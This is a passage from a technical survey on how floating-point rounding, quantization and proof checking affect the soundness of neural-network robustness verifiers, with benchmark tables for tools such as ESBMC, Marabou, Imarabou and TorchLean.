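The number format matters more than the choice of verifier. With rounding accounted for in float64, both verifiers still certified every picture they had certified without it, but in float16 they certified none. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, and 3,072 times the unit roundoff of float16 is 1.5, so the error bound is larger than the sum of the absolute values it applies to. Real errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but a worst-case bound must also cover the case where they don't.

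### Verifying the network as C code

A verifier can reproduce the effects of rounding exactly instead of bounding them. Software verifiers analyse ordinary programs and can follow floating-point operations one by one, in the order the programmer wrote them. Manino, Farias and colleagues tested whether these tools can handle neural networks written in C in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

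Their opening example is the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU. In real arithmetic, its output always rises when x rises. In float32, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. The output drops because adding 1 to the larger input gives 16.00000286, which is between two float32 numbers and rounds up to 16.00000381. Dividing by this larger number brings the result below 0.9375. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic could correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the conclusion would be false for the float32 program.

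The researchers built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 queries that range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 queries and fails in 462. They established the correct answers for the mathematical and activation functions by trying every float32 input. They then gave each of eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per query.

| Tool | Correct proofs | Correct counterexample reports | False proofs | False alarms |
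|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest unsettled. For certification, the number of proofs matters most, and even ESBMC proved only 76 of the 450 true properties. The tools did best on single layers, where they answered 42% of the queries correctly on average. Of 331 queries about networks from VNN-COMP, CBMC settled 80 and the other seven tools settled none, although the networks had at most 512 neurons.

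Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential. The C standard does not specify their exact results, which can differ between math libraries. When the researchers supplied the source code of one library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's false alarms on the affected queries disappeared. A correct proof about a C program may therefore depend on which math library the program uses.

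Software verifiers also have bugs. The benchmark's developers, who all work on ESBMC, report that an error in one of its proof methods caused many false proofs in the 2022 and 2023 versions. Nobody noticed the error until they released the first version of the benchmark. ESBMC's wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version, which is the one in the table. The 2025 version gave more correct answers (231) but also ten wrong ones. In 2026, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but only 114 correct ones.

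Converting the VNN-COMP networks to C also gave a rough measure of how often the choice of arithmetic matters. For two of the 208 queries with known counterexamples, none of the known counterexamples still worked in the C version. Manino and colleagues removed both queries from the benchmark because they no longer knew the right answers.

Verifying the code is most useful for small devices such as microcontrollers, which can run the same C program that the verifier checked. Running the same program also removes the uncertainty about the order of addition, if the compiler does not rearrange the arithmetic.

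### What the tools claim to cover

Murray sorts verifiers by the rounding errors they account for. The table follows his classification and adds JET.

| What the tool is meant to be sound about | Tools |
|---|---|
| The real-arithmetic network, without protection against the tool's own rounding | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NNV |
| The real-arithmetic network, with the tool's own rounding under control | Tobler and colleagues' certifier, PyRAT on a CPU, JET |
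| The deployed network in a stated number format | DeepZ, DeepPoly, GPUPoly, FMIPVerify, Murray's certifier |
| A particular C program | ESBMC, CBMC and other software verifiers |

Researchers disagree about the third row. Szász and colleagues' objection applies to ERAN's tools whenever the deployed network may use a different order of addition. Tsao and Talbot point out that DeepPoly and similar methods are incomplete, so developers often add a MILP solver to make them complete. The solver's rounding errors can make the combination unsound, as the earlier results for RefinePoly suggest.

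Murray's certifier avoids both problems because its bound holds whatever order the terms are added in, and it uses no solver. But it covers only fully connected networks with activations that add no rounding error, such as ReLU, and he leaves fused operations and hardware-specific routines to future work. Some of these should be easy to add. For example, a fused multiply-add computes a product and a sum with a single rounding, so each term is rounded no more times than the classical bound allows.

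Other changes also invalidate the bound, and may do so without a warning. If a library merges two layers before running the network, it rounds the combined weights, so the weights it uses differ from those the certifier analysed. If a GPU uses TF32 for a network that the user believes runs in float32, rounding each input can cause a relative error about 8,000 times larger than the certifier assumed.

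Murray found a smaller mismatch in TensorFlow. The IEEE standard has special numbers for results very close to zero, but TensorFlow replaces such results with 0 in float32 and float64, and offers no supported way to turn this off. He derived a version of his check that accounts for this, and the extra error is negligible in float32. But he ran his experiments with a CPU program that follows the standard, so his certificates apply to that program and not to the same networks in TensorFlow.

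## Networks whose arithmetic can be reproduced exactly

A developer can deploy a network whose arithmetic is fully determined in advance, so that a verifier can reproduce the calculation bit for bit instead of bounding the rounding error. The developer can either replace floating-point numbers with integers or keep floating point and fix the order of every operation.

### Whole-number sums

Quantization restricts a network's weights and the outputs of its neurons to a small number of levels, which the machine stores as integers. With 8 bits there are 256 levels. Developers quantize networks mainly to save memory, time and power. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, mention that Tesla designed its Autopilot computer to run 8-bit networks. In the networks they study, a neuron with integer inputs x and integer weights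 w computes

s = w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n + b

t = s/2^k, rounded down to a whole number

y = t, but at least 0 and at most 2^N − 1.

The second step scales the large sum back down, and the third is a ReLU with an upper limit. The network rounds only in the second step, where every machine rounds the same number.

Integer addition is exact, so the machines get the same s whatever order they add the terms in, as long as nothing overflows. Suppose a register replaces any value above 127 with 127. Then, working from left to right, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. To prevent overflow, Henzinger and colleagues calculate how large the register must be. Adding n products of two q-bit numbers takes at most 2q + log₂(n) + 1 bits, which is 27 bits for an 8-bit neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. By the same formula, a 32-bit register can hold the sum of 32,768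 such products.

Whole numbers also affect margins at the decision boundary. Suppose the two-pixel network receives brightness in tenths, from 0 to 10, and gives "flat" a score of 3. Around (5, 5), a radius of 0.15 allows each pixel only the values 4, 5 and 6, so the smallest margin is 1. With real numbers, the smallest margin was exactly zero, so a tiny error could change the verifier's answer. An integer margin can also be zero, but then every correct program computes zero. A verifier could answer this query by checking all nine inputs. With 784 pixels there would be about 10^374 inputs, so a verifier would still have to analyze the region as a whole.

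Quantizing a network does not guarantee that its arithmetic can be reproduced exactly. In the networks that *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers, only the stored weights are integers. The program converts them to floating point and does all its arithmetic in that form, so the result again depends on the order of addition.

### Rounding the error away

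A network can have exact results even if the library underneath it uses floating point. Jia and Rinard propose making every neuron output a multiple of a step s₀ and every weight a multiple of a step s₁. If the biases fit the same grid, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. Let E be a limit on the error of any implementation the user might run. If

s₀s₁ > 2E,

then rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum.

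For example, suppose both steps are 0.1, so exact sums are multiples of 0.01, and E is 0.004. If the exact sum is 0.37, the machine computes a value between 0.366 and 0.374, which rounds to 0.37. If E were 0.006, the machine might compute 0.376, which rounds to 0.38. The program must round after every layer so that errors don't spread to the next.

The limit E does not have to be tight, but the condition fails if E is too large. For a float32 neuron with 100 inputs, where inputs and weights have absolute values of at most 1, the order-independent bound from the previous section gives an E of about 0.0006, which easily satisfies the condition. E rises to about 0.037 with 784 inputs, and the condition fails.

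Steps that are powers of two avoid the problem. If both steps are 1/16, each product is a multiple of 1/256, and the sum of 784 products is at most 200,704 times 1/256. Float32 represents every whole number up to 16,777,216, so adding the products directly causes no rounding, whatever the order. Only routines such as Winograd convolution, which calculate with other intermediate values, then need the extra rounding step.

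### Binarized networks

Binarized networks are the extreme case, with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and hidden neurons that output 0 or 1, so computing a neuron's output only requires counting. For example, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 holds exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 1" and "x₃ is 0" are true. A SAT solver, which decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold together, can therefore search for counterexamples without floating-point arithmetic.

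In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) extended a SAT solver to handle such counts directly and trained the networks to be easy to verify. On the larger of their two convolutional designs, the solver averaged 2,443 seconds per image over a sample of 40 MNIST images at ε = 0.3. A training penalty that kept the neurons' thresholds low reduced this to 0.009 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.97%.

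The table compares results for their smaller design with published results for real-valued networks of the same design. The "certified" columns give verified accuracy, as in the previous section.

| Dataset and radius | Binarized: accuracy | Binarized: certified | Binarized: time per image | Real-valued: accuracy | Real-valued: certified | Real-valued: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
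| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.44% | 89.29% | 0.016 s | 98.68% | 94.33% | 5.47 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.31% | 66.42% | 0.015 s | 97.33% | 80.68% | 7.12 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.58% | 26.13% | 0.027 s | 61.12% | 45.93% | 66.08 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.75% | 18.93% | 0.033 s | 40.45% | 20.27% | 60.67 s |

The paper calls the certified shares "comparable" in most cases, but this overstates the similarity in the middle two rows. The larger design did better. On MNIST at 0.3, the verifier certified 77.59% of images for the binarized network and 59.6% for the real-valued one. About a quarter of the queries for the real-valued network timed out, and its certificates are also not protected against rounding errors.

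No query on a binarized network timed out, so the results also show how often a standard gradient attack misses counterexamples. In the second row, the attack left 80.70% of images correctly classified, but only 66.42% were robust. It therefore missed an existing counterexample for about one image in seven.

These networks contain normalization layers with real-valued constants, which the verifier converts into whole-number thresholds. The certificate is safe for a program that uses the same thresholds. If the deployed program instead evaluates those layers in floating point, rounding error could push a neuron very close to its threshold to the other side, and the certificate might not hold.

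### Networks with several bits

With N bits, where N is more than one, a neuron's output is a step function with up to 2^N levels. Methods that work well for ReLU networks work poorly here because they rely on each neuron having only a few straight pieces. Henzinger and colleagues instead translated the whole network into a formula about individual bits and gave it to an SMT solver. They first computed an interval for each neuron's possible values, which let them drop cases that could never occur and use fewer bits per number. They also reused multiplications, for example by computing 6x as 3x shifted by one binary digit.

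They tested a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters. At a radius of 1, their method settled all 99 queries, and an earlier encoding with the same underlying SAT solver settled 92. At a radius of 4, their method settled 54 of about 97 queries, and the earlier encoding settled 1. The median time on the queries that finished fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all the improvement came from using the intervals to eliminate ReLU cases. Without this simplification, the method settled 88 MNIST queries instead of 318.

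The same paper proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Henzinger and colleagues gave this as one reason verifiers for quantized networks lagged behind.

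The result is narrower than it sounds, as Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show:

| What the verifier receives | Linear properties, such as robustness | Properties about individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| A network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An unquantized network and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
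| An unquantized network and a floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

The extra difficulty appears only when the number of bits is a separate input. A user can write "1,000,000 bits" in a few characters, but numbers that wide are enormous, and the hardness proof uses neurons of exponential width. In an 8-bit network, a counterexample is a short list of integers that anyone can check by running the network, so the problem stays in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer properties, but their first row shows that those properties are not enough without the variable width.

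Verifying the robustness of a quantized network is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying that of a real-arithmetic one. This result concerns the worst case and does not mean that today's tools are fast. In November 2026, Debbas, Goubault and Putot still described the exact methods for quantized networks as computationally demanding and hard to scale, in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*.

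### Comparing the quantized network with the original

Much recent work estimates how far quantization can move a network from the original instead of using exact verification. If no score changes by more than d anywhere in the region, the margin falls by at most 2d. The two-pixel network's smallest margin is 0.1 at ε = 0.1, so its certificate also holds for a quantized version if d is below 0.05.

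Debbas and colleagues compute such limits by passing a region through both networks and subtracting the results. They describe the region as a central point plus a sum of terms that can each vary between −1 and 1, and replace each rounding step function with a sloping band that contains it. On ACAS Xu, the basic version ran nearly 300 times faster than the symbolic analysis in QEBVerif, an established tool. A more precise version gave error limits 70–85% narrower than QEBVerif's at the two smallest radii, but QEBVerif's were narrower at larger radii.

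In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) aim to preserve the original network's label for every possible input, not just those in a small region. For each label, their program CoMPAQt computes the largest margin with which the quantized network can assign that label when the original assigns a different one. The deployed system runs the 8-bit network first. If its margin is above the maximum computed for that label, the label must match the original's, and the system returns it. Otherwise, the system tries the 12-bit network, then the 16-bit one, and finally the original.

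The guarantee is much harder to obtain than agreement in practice. On one MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the plain 8-bit version agreed with the original on 98.66% of test images, but its margin was above the limit for only 13.95%. The margin was above the limit for 90.98% of images at 12 bits and 99.42% at 16 bits. Computing the limits usually took 30 to 90 minutes per label. Across the experiments, the full system reduced the estimated computation for multiplication by an average factor of 3.8 compared with float32. The estimate used a formula based on the number of bits, not measured time.

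In aircraft simulations with small collision-avoidance networks trained from ACAS Xu, an ordinary 8-bit version could lead to a path more than 13 miles from the one the floating-point networks produced. The corrected system followed the original path.

However, CoMPAQt has two weaknesses described earlier. It uses MIPVerify's encoding, which models the floating-point network in real arithmetic, and it relies on Gurobi to solve the resulting problem. When the original network's two highest scores nearly tie, rounding could still give it a different label from the one the system returns. A proof of agreement also does not show whether the original network is robust.

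*Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) presents a method that searches for the lowest precision at which the winning class stays the same, however much the scores change.

A verifier can instead do its own arithmetic in whole numbers. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, which lets a network's owner prove that a CROWN robustness check succeeded without revealing the weights. PANDA uses quantized arithmetic, and its bounds differ from CROWN's by single-digit percentages. The paper acknowledges that it has not established numerical soundness for the quantized network, and that PANDA cannot guarantee what CROWN would return in real or floating-point arithmetic.

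### Fixing the order in floating point

A developer who wants to keep floating-point arithmetic can make the network deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, bit for bit. This requires fixing the software version, the routine (often called a kernel) that computes each layer, and the order in which each routine adds its terms, and avoiding routines that use atomic additions.

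The loss of speed depends on how much the library's choices are restricted. It may be close to zero where the calculation already repeats, as it did without special settings in most of Cankaya's language-model experiments. Switching off automatic selection, which made AlphaFold 3 repeatable, can mean using a slower routine. Changes in batch size are harder to handle, because libraries divide a sum differently to keep the chip busy when there are few requests. A routine that adds in the same order for every batch size can't do this.

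Batch size can determine whether a backdoor is active. Szász and colleagues ran the easiest of their order-detecting networks in PyTorch on a GPU. Accuracy was 0.11% when the network processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. The pattern was reversed with another library, Flux, on a CPU. Repeating the test at only one batch size would not have revealed the other behaviour.

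A certificate for a completely deterministic network can still be false if the verifier assumes a different order of operations, precision or rounding rule than the deployed network uses. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about these details, because covering every environment would take too much computation. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding error has a known limit.

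Following the order of operations is easier for a single input, as in Cankaya's CPU program, than for a whole region. Linear bound propagation would need explicit error terms even for a deterministic network, because it cancels terms that the network computes. Jia and Rinard suggest that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results apply to. For a deterministic floating-point network, that statement would have to include the kernels, the number format and the batch size, and a software update could make it outdated.

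## Proofs that a separate program can check

Testing finds only some of a verifier's bugs, and proving the whole program correct is usually impractical. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex multi-platform library that would be "close to infeasible" to verify directly. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof whenever it returns "unsat", and a much smaller program, the proof checker, can check each step. A bug or rounding error in the verifier may then produce a faulty proof, but the checker should reject it.

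Only "unsat" answers need such proofs. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain why some of these proofs will probably be very long, whatever method the verifier uses. Verification is NP-complete, and every false property has a short refutation in the form of a counterexample. If every true property also had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

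### Adding constraints up to a contradiction

Suppose a verifier has to show that no number x satisfies both x ≤ 1 and x − 2 ≥ 0. The constraint x ≤ 1 is the same as 1 − x ≥ 0. Adding the two constraints gives

(1 − x) + (x − 2) = −1 ≥ 0,

which is false, so no such x exists. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (1, 1), which records how many times to take each constraint. A checker multiplies, adds and looks at the sign of the result. As with Neumaier and Shcherbina's safe bounds, bad multipliers do no harm. With (1, 0), for example, the sum is 1 − x ≥ 0. That is not a contradiction, so the checker rejects the certificate.

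Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. A list of such multipliers is a Farkas certificate.

A ReLU network is linear when the set of active neurons is fixed. Isac and colleagues used this to add proofs to the verifier Marabou. Like branch and bound, Marabou splits a problem into cases according to whether a neuron is active, until the linear constraints in every case contradict one another. The proof is a tree that has the same shape as this search. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf holds a Farkas certificate showing that its case contains no counterexample.

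For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, the tree needs one split and two leaves. Let z = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and let h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(−z) be the hidden neurons' outputs. A counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ to be at least 0.3. If z ≥ 0, then h₁ = z. The input to the other neuron is at most 0, so h₂ ≤ 0. The certificate for this leaf takes each of four constraints once:

(h₁ + h₂ − 0.3) + (z − h₁) + (0 − h₂) + (0.2 − z) = −0.1.

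If the constraints held, no bracket would be negative, but the sum is negative, so this case contains no counterexample. The case z ≤ 0 is symmetric.

The step from −z ≤ 0 to h₂ ≤ 0 relies on how the ReLU works and can't be derived by adding linear constraints. The proof records such steps separately as lemmas, each of which must match a rule on a short list built into the checker. The checker must confirm that the two sides of every split cover all possibilities, that every lemma follows a permitted rule, and that the constraints at every leaf add up to a contradiction.

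Marabou may tighten the limits on its variables thousands of times during a search, and most of these changes are not used in the final contradiction. To save memory, it keeps one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower limit and one for its upper limit, and updates them as the limits change, instead of storing a proof for each linear tightening.

### Checking 1.46 million leaves

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned "unsat" for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves from 16 queries. The researchers then gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that it contained no counterexample. Marabou's conclusions about these leaves were therefore right, but its certificates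 for them were wrong, probably because of rounding.

Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them was usually faster than solving the queries. But the researchers switched off the parts of Marabou's bound tightening that could not yet produce proofs, so a user would also lose any speed those parts provide.

The proofs also don't cover the stage in which Marabou simplifies each query before the search begins. A bug there could lead Marabou to produce a correct proof about the wrong problem. In Zombori and colleagues' attack on MIPVerify, the error often arose at the corresponding stage.

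### The size of the proofs

The size of a proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) measured proof sizes in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. For ACAS Xu networks, which have only 300 hidden neurons, an average proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers for leaves and lemmas. A list can have an entry for each of the problem's roughly 600 equations, so a proof could hold up to about 180 million numbers. Marabou had 16 GB of memory and ran out on 57 of the 180 queries.

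Their remedy is to delete lemmas that the proof does not need. When Marabou finishes a leaf, it traces which lemmas the leaf's certificate uses, which lemmas those depend on, and so on. It can delete any lemma that nothing depends on. A further step removes lemmas that a certificate uses but can do without. If a leaf adds up to −2, for example, and a lemma contributes −1 of that, the total is still negative without the lemma, so the contradiction still holds.

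The table gives averages for the four benchmarks from the verification competition on which Marabou could produce proofs at a reasonable speed.

| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers | After trimming | Checking time | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| CORA (image classifier) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
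| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

On the CORA benchmark, whose network has 1,750 hidden neurons, checking an untrimmed proof took longer than verification, which averaged 1,278 seconds. Trimming increased verification time by 24% on CORA and by 2% to 11% on the other three benchmarks, but it also saved memory. On ACAS Xu, tracing without the slack step eliminated memory failures and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

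The lists of multipliers can also speed up the search. *PICID* (2025) uses them to identify combinations of active and inactive neurons that cannot contain a counterexample, so the verifier does not explore them again.

So far, the method covers only a small part of what verifiers do. Isac and colleagues restricted it to piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU, and left smooth functions such as tanh for future work, so it would not have covered the vision transformers on which Marabou reported false proofs in 2023. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* adds that newer verifiers, which give probabilistic guarantees, have no proof certificates yet.

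### The checker's own arithmetic

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a verifier with an external checker is only as reliable as the checker. The original checker for Marabou was a C++ program that computed in floating point, so it could make the same kind of error it was supposed to detect. Isac and colleagues argued that the checker was more stable than a verifier because it never has to divide.

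Avoiding division does not prevent absorption, however. To check a leaf, the program adds up the largest value each term can take and accepts if the total is negative. Suppose these values are 2^53, 1, −2^53 and −0.5. The exact total is 0.5, so there is no contradiction. But if a float64 program adds them in this order, it loses the 1, gets −0.5 and accepts the leaf. Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but the networks that Zombori and colleagues built do.

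In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore rewrote the checker in Imandra, a commercial theorem prover with its own programming language. Imandra computes with exact numbers of any length and lets developers run a program and prove theorems about it in the same system. At that stage, they had proved only some facts of linear algebra that a correctness proof would need. On ACAS Xu proofs, the new checker took about 150 times as long as the C++ one, but always less than 40 minutes.

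The next version, Imarabou, has a proved core. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, used Imandra to prove three things:

- If the checker accepts a leaf, the linear constraints at that leaf have no solution.
- The two sides of a ReLU split cover every possibility.
- All eight of Marabou's rules for ReLU lemmas are valid.

They have not yet combined these results to prove that no counterexample exists whenever the checker accepts a whole tree. Until they do, a mistake in the code that connects the steps could still make the checker accept a false proof.

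This reliability comes with much slower checking. On 90 proofs about a robot-navigation network, the C++ checker took an average of 0.05 seconds and Imarabou about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every proof, so exact arithmetic did not change any result in this test. The researchers attribute much of the slowdown to data structures chosen to make proofs easier, and they expect to reduce it. If the same ratio held for ACAS Xu, an average untrimmed proof would take about a day and a half to check, and a trimmed one more than four hours.

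Cordeiro and colleagues suggest writing the same checking algorithm in several languages so that users could choose between precision and speed. A developer could use a fast checker during development and an exact one for the final certificate.

### Certificates made of fractions

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a certificate format that does not depend on any particular verifier. A solver may search in floating point, but it must export its multipliers as fractions, which a checker then tests in exact arithmetic. The checker can represent the network's weights exactly, because every floating-point weight is a fraction.

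The format has two kinds of certificate. A Farkas certificate shows that a set of constraints has no solution, and an entailment certificate shows that the constraints imply a further inequality. In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.15, for instance, linear bounds give

h₁ ≤ z/2 + 3/20 and h₂ ≤ −z/2 + 3/20.

Adding each bound once gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 3/10, so the margin is at least zero. The exact certificate proves this for the borderline case from the first section, where the smallest margin is exactly zero.

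An entailment certificate is also the right kind to use here, because a Farkas certificate in this format cannot directly rule out a margin strictly below zero. Its constraints include their endpoints. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, the Farkas certificate rules out only margins of −1/12 or less, while an entailment certificate rules out every margin below zero.

The format is stricter about small errors than Marabou's. In the earlier example with x ≤ 1 and x − 2 ≥ 0, suppose a solver returns the multipliers 1 and 0.999. The sum is −0.998 − 0.001x ≥ 0, so x does not cancel completely. Marabou's checker has bounds for every variable, so it finds a contradiction if x cannot be negative. Gokavarapu's checker requires x to cancel exactly and rejects the certificate, unless the solver adds x ≥ 0 as another constraint with multiplier 0.001. A solver that works in floating point would therefore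 have to repair its multipliers before exporting them.

The paper also proves that if constraints on d variables have no solution, some Farkas certificate uses at most d + 1 of those constraints. An ACAS Xu network has about 610 variables in this format, so a leaf needs at most about 611 multipliers, however many extra constraints the solver has generated. A list of that length is no shorter than one of Marabou's. The proofs are so large because they have so many leaves, and the bound does not reduce that number. The paper demonstrates its checks on examples small enough to work by hand.

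### Proving the certifier itself correct

If a certifier is simple enough, its developers can prove the code correct once instead of proving each answer separately. Tobler and colleagues did this for Lipschitz certification. They cite a rule of thumb that verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it, which is manageable for a short formula but not for a verifier like Marabou.

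The certifier is written in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what each routine must do and an automatic prover checks that the code does it. The main theorem is that if the certifier approves a list of scores at radius ε, and an input produces exactly those scores, then every input within ε of it has the same label.

Tobler and colleagues also found two bugs in the earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, in addition to its rounding problem. One was in the routine that computes the Lipschitz constants. The researchers took a conventionally trained MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. These changes cancel, so the network's true robustness stayed the same. But the certifier's Lipschitz constants became far too small, and it reported a verified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. The researchers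 found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The other bug made the certifier approve any output in which all the scores were equal, at any radius. The slightest change to the input can break such a tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and the researchers found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

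Even without these bugs, the earlier design could not have passed Dafny's check. Its method for estimating how much each layer can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so the estimate may be too small. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches the true value from above, which Murray's certifier also uses.

On an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the verified certifier approved 95.74% of test pictures, almost as many as the unverified one, which approved 95.76%. Adversarial attacks showed that the true share of robust pictures was at most 1.72 percentage points higher than the verified figure. Each check took about 8 milliseconds. The Lipschitz constants had to be calculated once beforehand, which took 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and hours for CIFAR-10.

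The theorem relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of the spectral norm, all of which the researchers entered into Dafny as assumptions. All three are standard, so they add little risk. The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the constants that most networks add to each neuron's sum.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes real arithmetic, through the words "exactly those scores". A deployed network's rounded scores usually differ slightly from the exact ones, and when they do, the theorem does not apply to that input. Murray's false certificates rely on this difference, so they do not contradict the theorem.

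### One definition for running and proving

Every method so far assumes that the verifier received the right network. A developer usually trains a network in PyTorch, exports it to an ONNX file and gives the file to a verifier, and each conversion can change the function the network computes. For example, if the export handles the edges of an image differently, the verifier may correctly certify a network other than the one in use.

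*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) presents a library that avoids this by using a single definition of the network throughout. TorchLean runs in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean accepts a theorem only after its kernel, a small proof checker, has confirmed every step of the proof. The developer writes the network once, in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean converts it into a graph of basic operations. It uses this graph to train and run the network and to prove theorems about it. Only the kind of number changes between these uses, from exact real numbers to intervals, linear bounds or float32.

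The float32 version matters most for the deployed network. Lean's kernel cannot reason about the language's built-in floating-point numbers, so George and colleagues wrote their own float32 model, IEEE32Exec. It reproduces the format bit by bit, including infinities and the subnormal numbers near zero. They also proved that its core operations return the exact result rounded once, as long as nothing overflows. One can therefore prove in Lean that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right in float32, gives 0.

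However, running a network in this model is extremely slow. One stage of training a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, about 80,000 times as long.

TorchLean can call GPU routines for speed, but Lean's kernel does not check them. The library pairs each routine with the operation it should compute and treats their agreement as an explicit assumption, with conditions on the number format, the rounding and the order of addition. Tests can support this assumption but do not prove it.

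George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 robustness queries about fully connected MNIST networks. Interval bounds computed in Lean proved none of them, and CROWN-style linear bounds proved six. An external program that optimizes the bounds on a GPU proved 13, but TorchLean treats such results as proved only after its own checker replays them. George and colleagues call the six results from Lean verified, but for this benchmark the checker used Lean's fast built-in floating point, which the kernel cannot inspect. These six certificates therefore depend on unproved arithmetic, as those from Marabou's C++ checker do.

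TorchLean also does not yet include all of α,β-CROWN. It can check bounds that such a verifier exports, but the developers are still working on the search that splits a problem into cases.

### What each approach leaves to trust

The trusted base of a certificate is everything that must be correct for the certificate's guarantee to hold. In every row below, it also includes the hardware and the statement of the property. For example, no checker would detect that someone had typed the wrong radius into that statement.

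| Approach | What an accepted result establishes | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier without proofs | Nothing independent of the verifier | The whole verifier, its solver and libraries, and their rounding |
| Marabou with the C++ checker | The simplified query has no counterexample | The checker and its floating-point arithmetic, and Marabou's reading and simplification of the query |
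| Marabou with Imarabou | The same, in exact arithmetic | The unproved parts of the checker, Imandra, its compiler and its library for exact numbers, and Marabou's reading and simplification of the query |
| Gokavarapu's certificates | A set of linear constraints has no solution, or implies another constraint | The program that checks the fractions, and the translation of the network into constraints and cases |
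| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | No input within ε of one with exactly these scores has a different label | Dafny and its compiler, three assumed facts, the program that reads the weights, and the exactness of the scores |
| TorchLean | The network's graph has the property, for a stated kind of number | Lean's kernel, the import of any outside network, and any built-in floating point, GPU routine or external numerical tool that the result uses |

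Checking a proof in exact arithmetic protects the user from most bugs in the verifier and from rounding in its solver. But as with an exact verifier, the result applies only to the real-arithmetic network. A theorem about the deployed network has to include the rounding. Murray's corrected check does this, and he verified its error analysis in the proof assistant Rocq. TorchLean's float32 model would also allow such theorems, but they would hold only for a device that performs the same operations in the same order.

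## Using verification results as evidence of safety

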